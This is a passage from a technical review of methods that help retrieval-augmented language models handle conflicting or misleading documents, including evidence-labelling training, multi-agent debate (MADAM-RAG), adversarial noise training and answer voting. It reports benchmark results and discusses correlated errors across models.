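Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to reason in writing about conflicts between documents. The model first labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant, and records its key fact and the quality of its source. It then classifies the whole set as one of five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. Finally, it writes either an answer with citations or a statement that the evidence is insufficient.

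The researchers tested the models on 736 questions, 128 of which the documents could not answer. They measured abstention with an F1 score, which the paper calls "Refusal F1". It is high only when a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and on few others. Untrained models scored at most 0.429, whatever the wording of the prompt, and trained ones scored at least 0.826. The trained models behaved much the same when the researchers cut the instructions from 1,965 words to 40.

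When the documents allowed only one correct conclusion, training did not consistently help the models reach it. They did so more often in 7 of 12 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The method therefore looks useful mainly for deciding when to abstain. Only 20 examples in the training and validation data and 37 in the test data contained misinformation, so the results provide little evidence about false documents in particular. The study did not measure harm. The method's main practical drawback is that its outputs were about ten times as long as those of models trained to give only an answer, so users would have to wait longer for them.

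#### A debate among documents

A model that reads every document at once may favour the answer that appears most often. Wang and colleagues, who built the RAMDocs benchmark, designed MADAM-RAG to give each document a separate hearing:

1. For each retrieved document, a separate copy of the same model (an "agent") answers the question from that document alone and explains its answer.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads the agents' answers and explanations. It combines answers that can all be right, such as the birth years of two men named Michael Jordan, and discards those that look unreliable.
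3. Each agent receives the aggregator's summary, rereads its own document, and keeps or changes its answer.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, but stops early if no agent changes its answer.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of ordinary RAG and MADAM-RAG. FaithEval questions have one right answer and inconsistent passages, AmbigDocs questions have several right answers, and RAMDocs combines both difficulties.

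| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3 → 43.1 | 54.2 → 58.2 | 32.6 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5 → 57.7 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 20.6 → 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 → 38.5 | 51.5 → 63.0 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

The debate helped in every case, but least on the mixed benchmark. Another method, Astute RAG, groups passages that agree and gives the answer of the most reliable group. It improved GPT-4o-mini's score on FaithEval to 34.0% but cut its score on AmbigDocs from 51.5% to 15.0%. Choosing a single answer helps against planted errors, but it rejects correct answers when there are several.

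Wang and colleagues argue that including a false answer can be worse than leaving out a true one, though they did not measure harm. By that standard, MADAM-RAG still performs poorly. Even after three rounds with Llama-3.3-70B, only about 69% of the answers it listed on RAMDocs were correct.

Giving each document its own agent keeps a lone document from being overlooked, but copied documents still aren't independent evidence. In the dose example, three agents would defend the old limit and one would defend the new limit. The aggregator reads only what the agents write, so it can't resolve the conflict unless the fourth agent mentions that its guideline is newer and replaces the leaflet.

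Debate is also slow and expensive. With five or six documents and three rounds, it takes about 20 calls to the model instead of one. The agents in each round can work at the same time, but the user still waits for up to six calls in sequence.

### Training on noisy evidence

In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train models to resist bad passages. They prepared four inputs for each training question. One contained only a correct passage, and the other three each added a passage that was irrelevant, distracting, or edited to replace the right answer with a wrong one.

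At each step, the method computes the model's loss on all four inputs, where a higher loss means a lower probability for the right answer. It then trains mainly on the input the model handles worst:

L = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)².

The second term discourages the model from handling some kinds of noise better than others. The model also learns to classify the kind of noise it receives.

Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

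| Training | Correct passage only | Irrelevant added | Distracting added | False added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| On correct passages | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| On all four inputs equally | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| On the worst input at each step | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Including every kind of noise in training raised the average score by about 10 points over training on correct passages. Concentrating on the worst input added another 2.5 points.

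The researchers did not measure harm or abstention. A correct passage was always present, so the model never learned what to do without one. Li and colleagues' last term covers that case. Because passages with replaced answers were always wrong in this training, a model could also learn to rely on its memory over any surprising passage, and then reject a true new finding. The researchers did not test this.

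Later work trains models on more varied documents. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) trains a model to condense retrieved passages, some of which are falsified at random. If three passages support the answer, each has a one-in-four chance of being the one falsified, and all three stay true in the remaining quarter of cases, so the model doesn't learn to expect a false passage every time. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces half of the retrieved documents with partly relevant or irrelevant ones and shuffles them. Shuffling makes the model depend less on document position and encourages it to use separate scores of each document's quality. Both methods reduce the influence of bad passages, but condensing the passages could also remove a warning that the user needed.

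### Sampling and voting

#### Asking the same model again

The last chance to catch an error comes after the model has answered. Wind and colleagues tested whether eight of SaFE-Scale's models improved when each answered a question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and the most common answer was used as the final one.

| Condition | Accuracy, one answer → vote (%) | High-risk errors, one answer → vote (%) | Seconds per question |
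|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 79.3 → 80.0 | 9.4 → 9.1 | 42.0 → 46.8 |
| Conflict evidence | 94.5 → 94.6 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 40.3 → 44.1 |
| Standard RAG | 80.8 → 81.2 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 45.7 → 55.5 |

Average rates of accuracy and harm each changed by at most one percentage point. The delay was modest, but generating 20 answers takes far more computation than generating one.

Voting among a model's replies corrects mistakes it makes occasionally but reinforces those it makes most of the time. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time and is otherwise right, a vote among 20 replies is almost always right, but if it gives that wrong answer 80% of the time, the vote is almost always wrong. The gain was probably small here because the models produced their single answers by choosing the most likely token at each step, which left little random error for voting to remove.

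#### Asking three models

Wind and colleagues also combined models into four fixed groups of three and used each group's majority answer. On average, a group did slightly worse than its best member on accuracy, high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence, and the same on unsafe answers. This is a demanding comparison because an operator may not know in advance which member is best.

Which models vote together seems to matter. A group of Qwen-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B made high-risk errors on 4.5% of the questions when answering closed-book, compared with 8.0% when Qwen-3-32B voted with two smaller Qwen models. Gemma and Mistral may simply have been safer on their own than the smaller Qwen models.

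The more worrying result is synchronized failure, Wind and colleagues' term for all three models choosing the same wrong answer. This happened on 5.9% of the questions closed-book and 6.5% with standard RAG. For the group of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1, it happened on 9.0% of the questions with standard RAG. If three models each erred independently on 20% of four-option questions and chose among the wrong options at random, they would all choose the same wrong answer less than 0.1% of the time.

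Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. The groups' majority answers were wrong on 17% of the questions closed-book, and about a third of those errors were unanimous. With standard RAG, the majority answers were wrong on 14.5% of the questions, and about 45% of those errors were unanimous. A system that abstained whenever the models disagreed would avoid the other errors, but it would also withhold every correct answer on which one model dissented. The published averages do not show how many such answers there were.

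#### Why errors agree

Each answer's error can be divided into a part that changes from one reply to the next and a part that belongs to the question. For a numerical estimate, the variance of the average of n replies is

σ²_question + σ²_reply / n.

Averaging twenty replies from one model cuts the variance due to random differences between replies to a twentieth, but leaves the error in the model's own average unchanged. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Each model's replies varied independently around its own average, but that average was often wrong in the same direction as other models' averages. The correlation between models was about 0.6 to 0.7 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values.

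Models probably make the same errors partly because they learn from much of the same text, so they can learn the same mistake or miss the same fact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they share characteristics or are both accurate overall. Choosing the most accurate models for a vote may therefore select models that make the same errors. Errors in the answer key can also make models appear to share errors, because every model that answers correctly is then marked wrong.

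In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

Models can also fail together because they share evidence. In SaFE-Scale, every model received the same retrieved passages, so a misleading passage could affect all three members of a group at once. Synchronized failure rose from 5.9% to 6.5% with standard RAG, which fits this explanation, but the increase is only about one question in 200. Retrieval can't be the only cause, because models also failed together without documents. On one question about a child's brain scan, all 34 models were wrong without documents, so no vote among them could have helped,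 and 33 of them made a high-risk error.

#### When models discuss instead of voting

Other medical evidence is more favourable to combining models. *First, do NOHARM* found that teams of AI agents reduced the potential for harm compared with general-purpose models working alone. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) also used harm as a main outcome. It had councils of four models deliberate on 100 eye cases, and suggests that structured disagreement may explain the benefit.

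These results are compatible with SaFE-Scale's. Most severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions, which a second model can correct by suggesting the missing test. In SaFE-Scale, models could only vote for one of the listed options, without seeing one another's reasons. However, discussion takes longer than voting, and if every model has read the same outdated guideline, they may still all agree on the wrong treatment.
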